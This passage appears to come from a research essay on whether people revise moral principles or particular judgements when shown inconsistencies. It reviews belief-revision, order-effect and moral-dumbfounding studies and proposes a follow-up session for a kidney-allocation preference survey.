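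It is hard to say whether people would treat moral principles the same way. A rule such as transitivity is abstract and favours no particular gamble, whereas a moral principle, such as giving parents no special priority, directly opposes some choices people may care about. When a principle conflicts with such a choice, people could just as well keep the choice and qualify the principle.

In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), 62 people explained nine inconsistencies between general rules and particular facts. They mostly discarded or modified the general rule, often by explaining why it did not apply. A survey that shows people a contradiction and automatically corrects the individual answer would therefore misrepresent anyone who resolves it by changing the principle. However, these were everyday factual beliefs, and the design assumed that people would accept the new information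 that caused the conflict.

The evidence from moral judgements is less direct. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell claim that people change their moral opinions when they notice that they have treated similar cases differently. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that the three papers they cite, by Petrinovich and O'Neill and by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, are all studies of order effects. People in such studies may be trying to keep a later verdict consistent with an earlier one. If so, their conclusions depend on which case they see first, and consistency alone cannot show which judgement was mistaken.

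Studies of moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgement without being able to justify it, record people's judgements before and after challenging their reasons. *Just wrong?* reports that the share of people who called an action wrong changed by less than five percentage points in 12 of 13 comparisons and fell from 30% to 19% in the other. Individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals. The studies also challenged people's lack of reasons rather than a conflict between two of their own answers, so people who kept their judgement might still resolve such a conflict.

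A kidney survey could test revision directly by adding a sixth session. Researchers would show a participant their two choices of A and three of B, and ask whether one answer was a mistake, they had changed their mind, or both choices still seemed acceptable. They would also ask for a reason, and repeat the choice between A and B a few weeks later without reminding the participant of earlier answers. Half of the participants would see their A answers first and the other half their B answers. If most people settled on the same answer in either order and still gave it weeks later, that would be a better basis for the learner's estimate than any weighting of the original five answers. If people mostly settled on whichever answer they saw first, the estimate should leave the choice between A and B unresolved.
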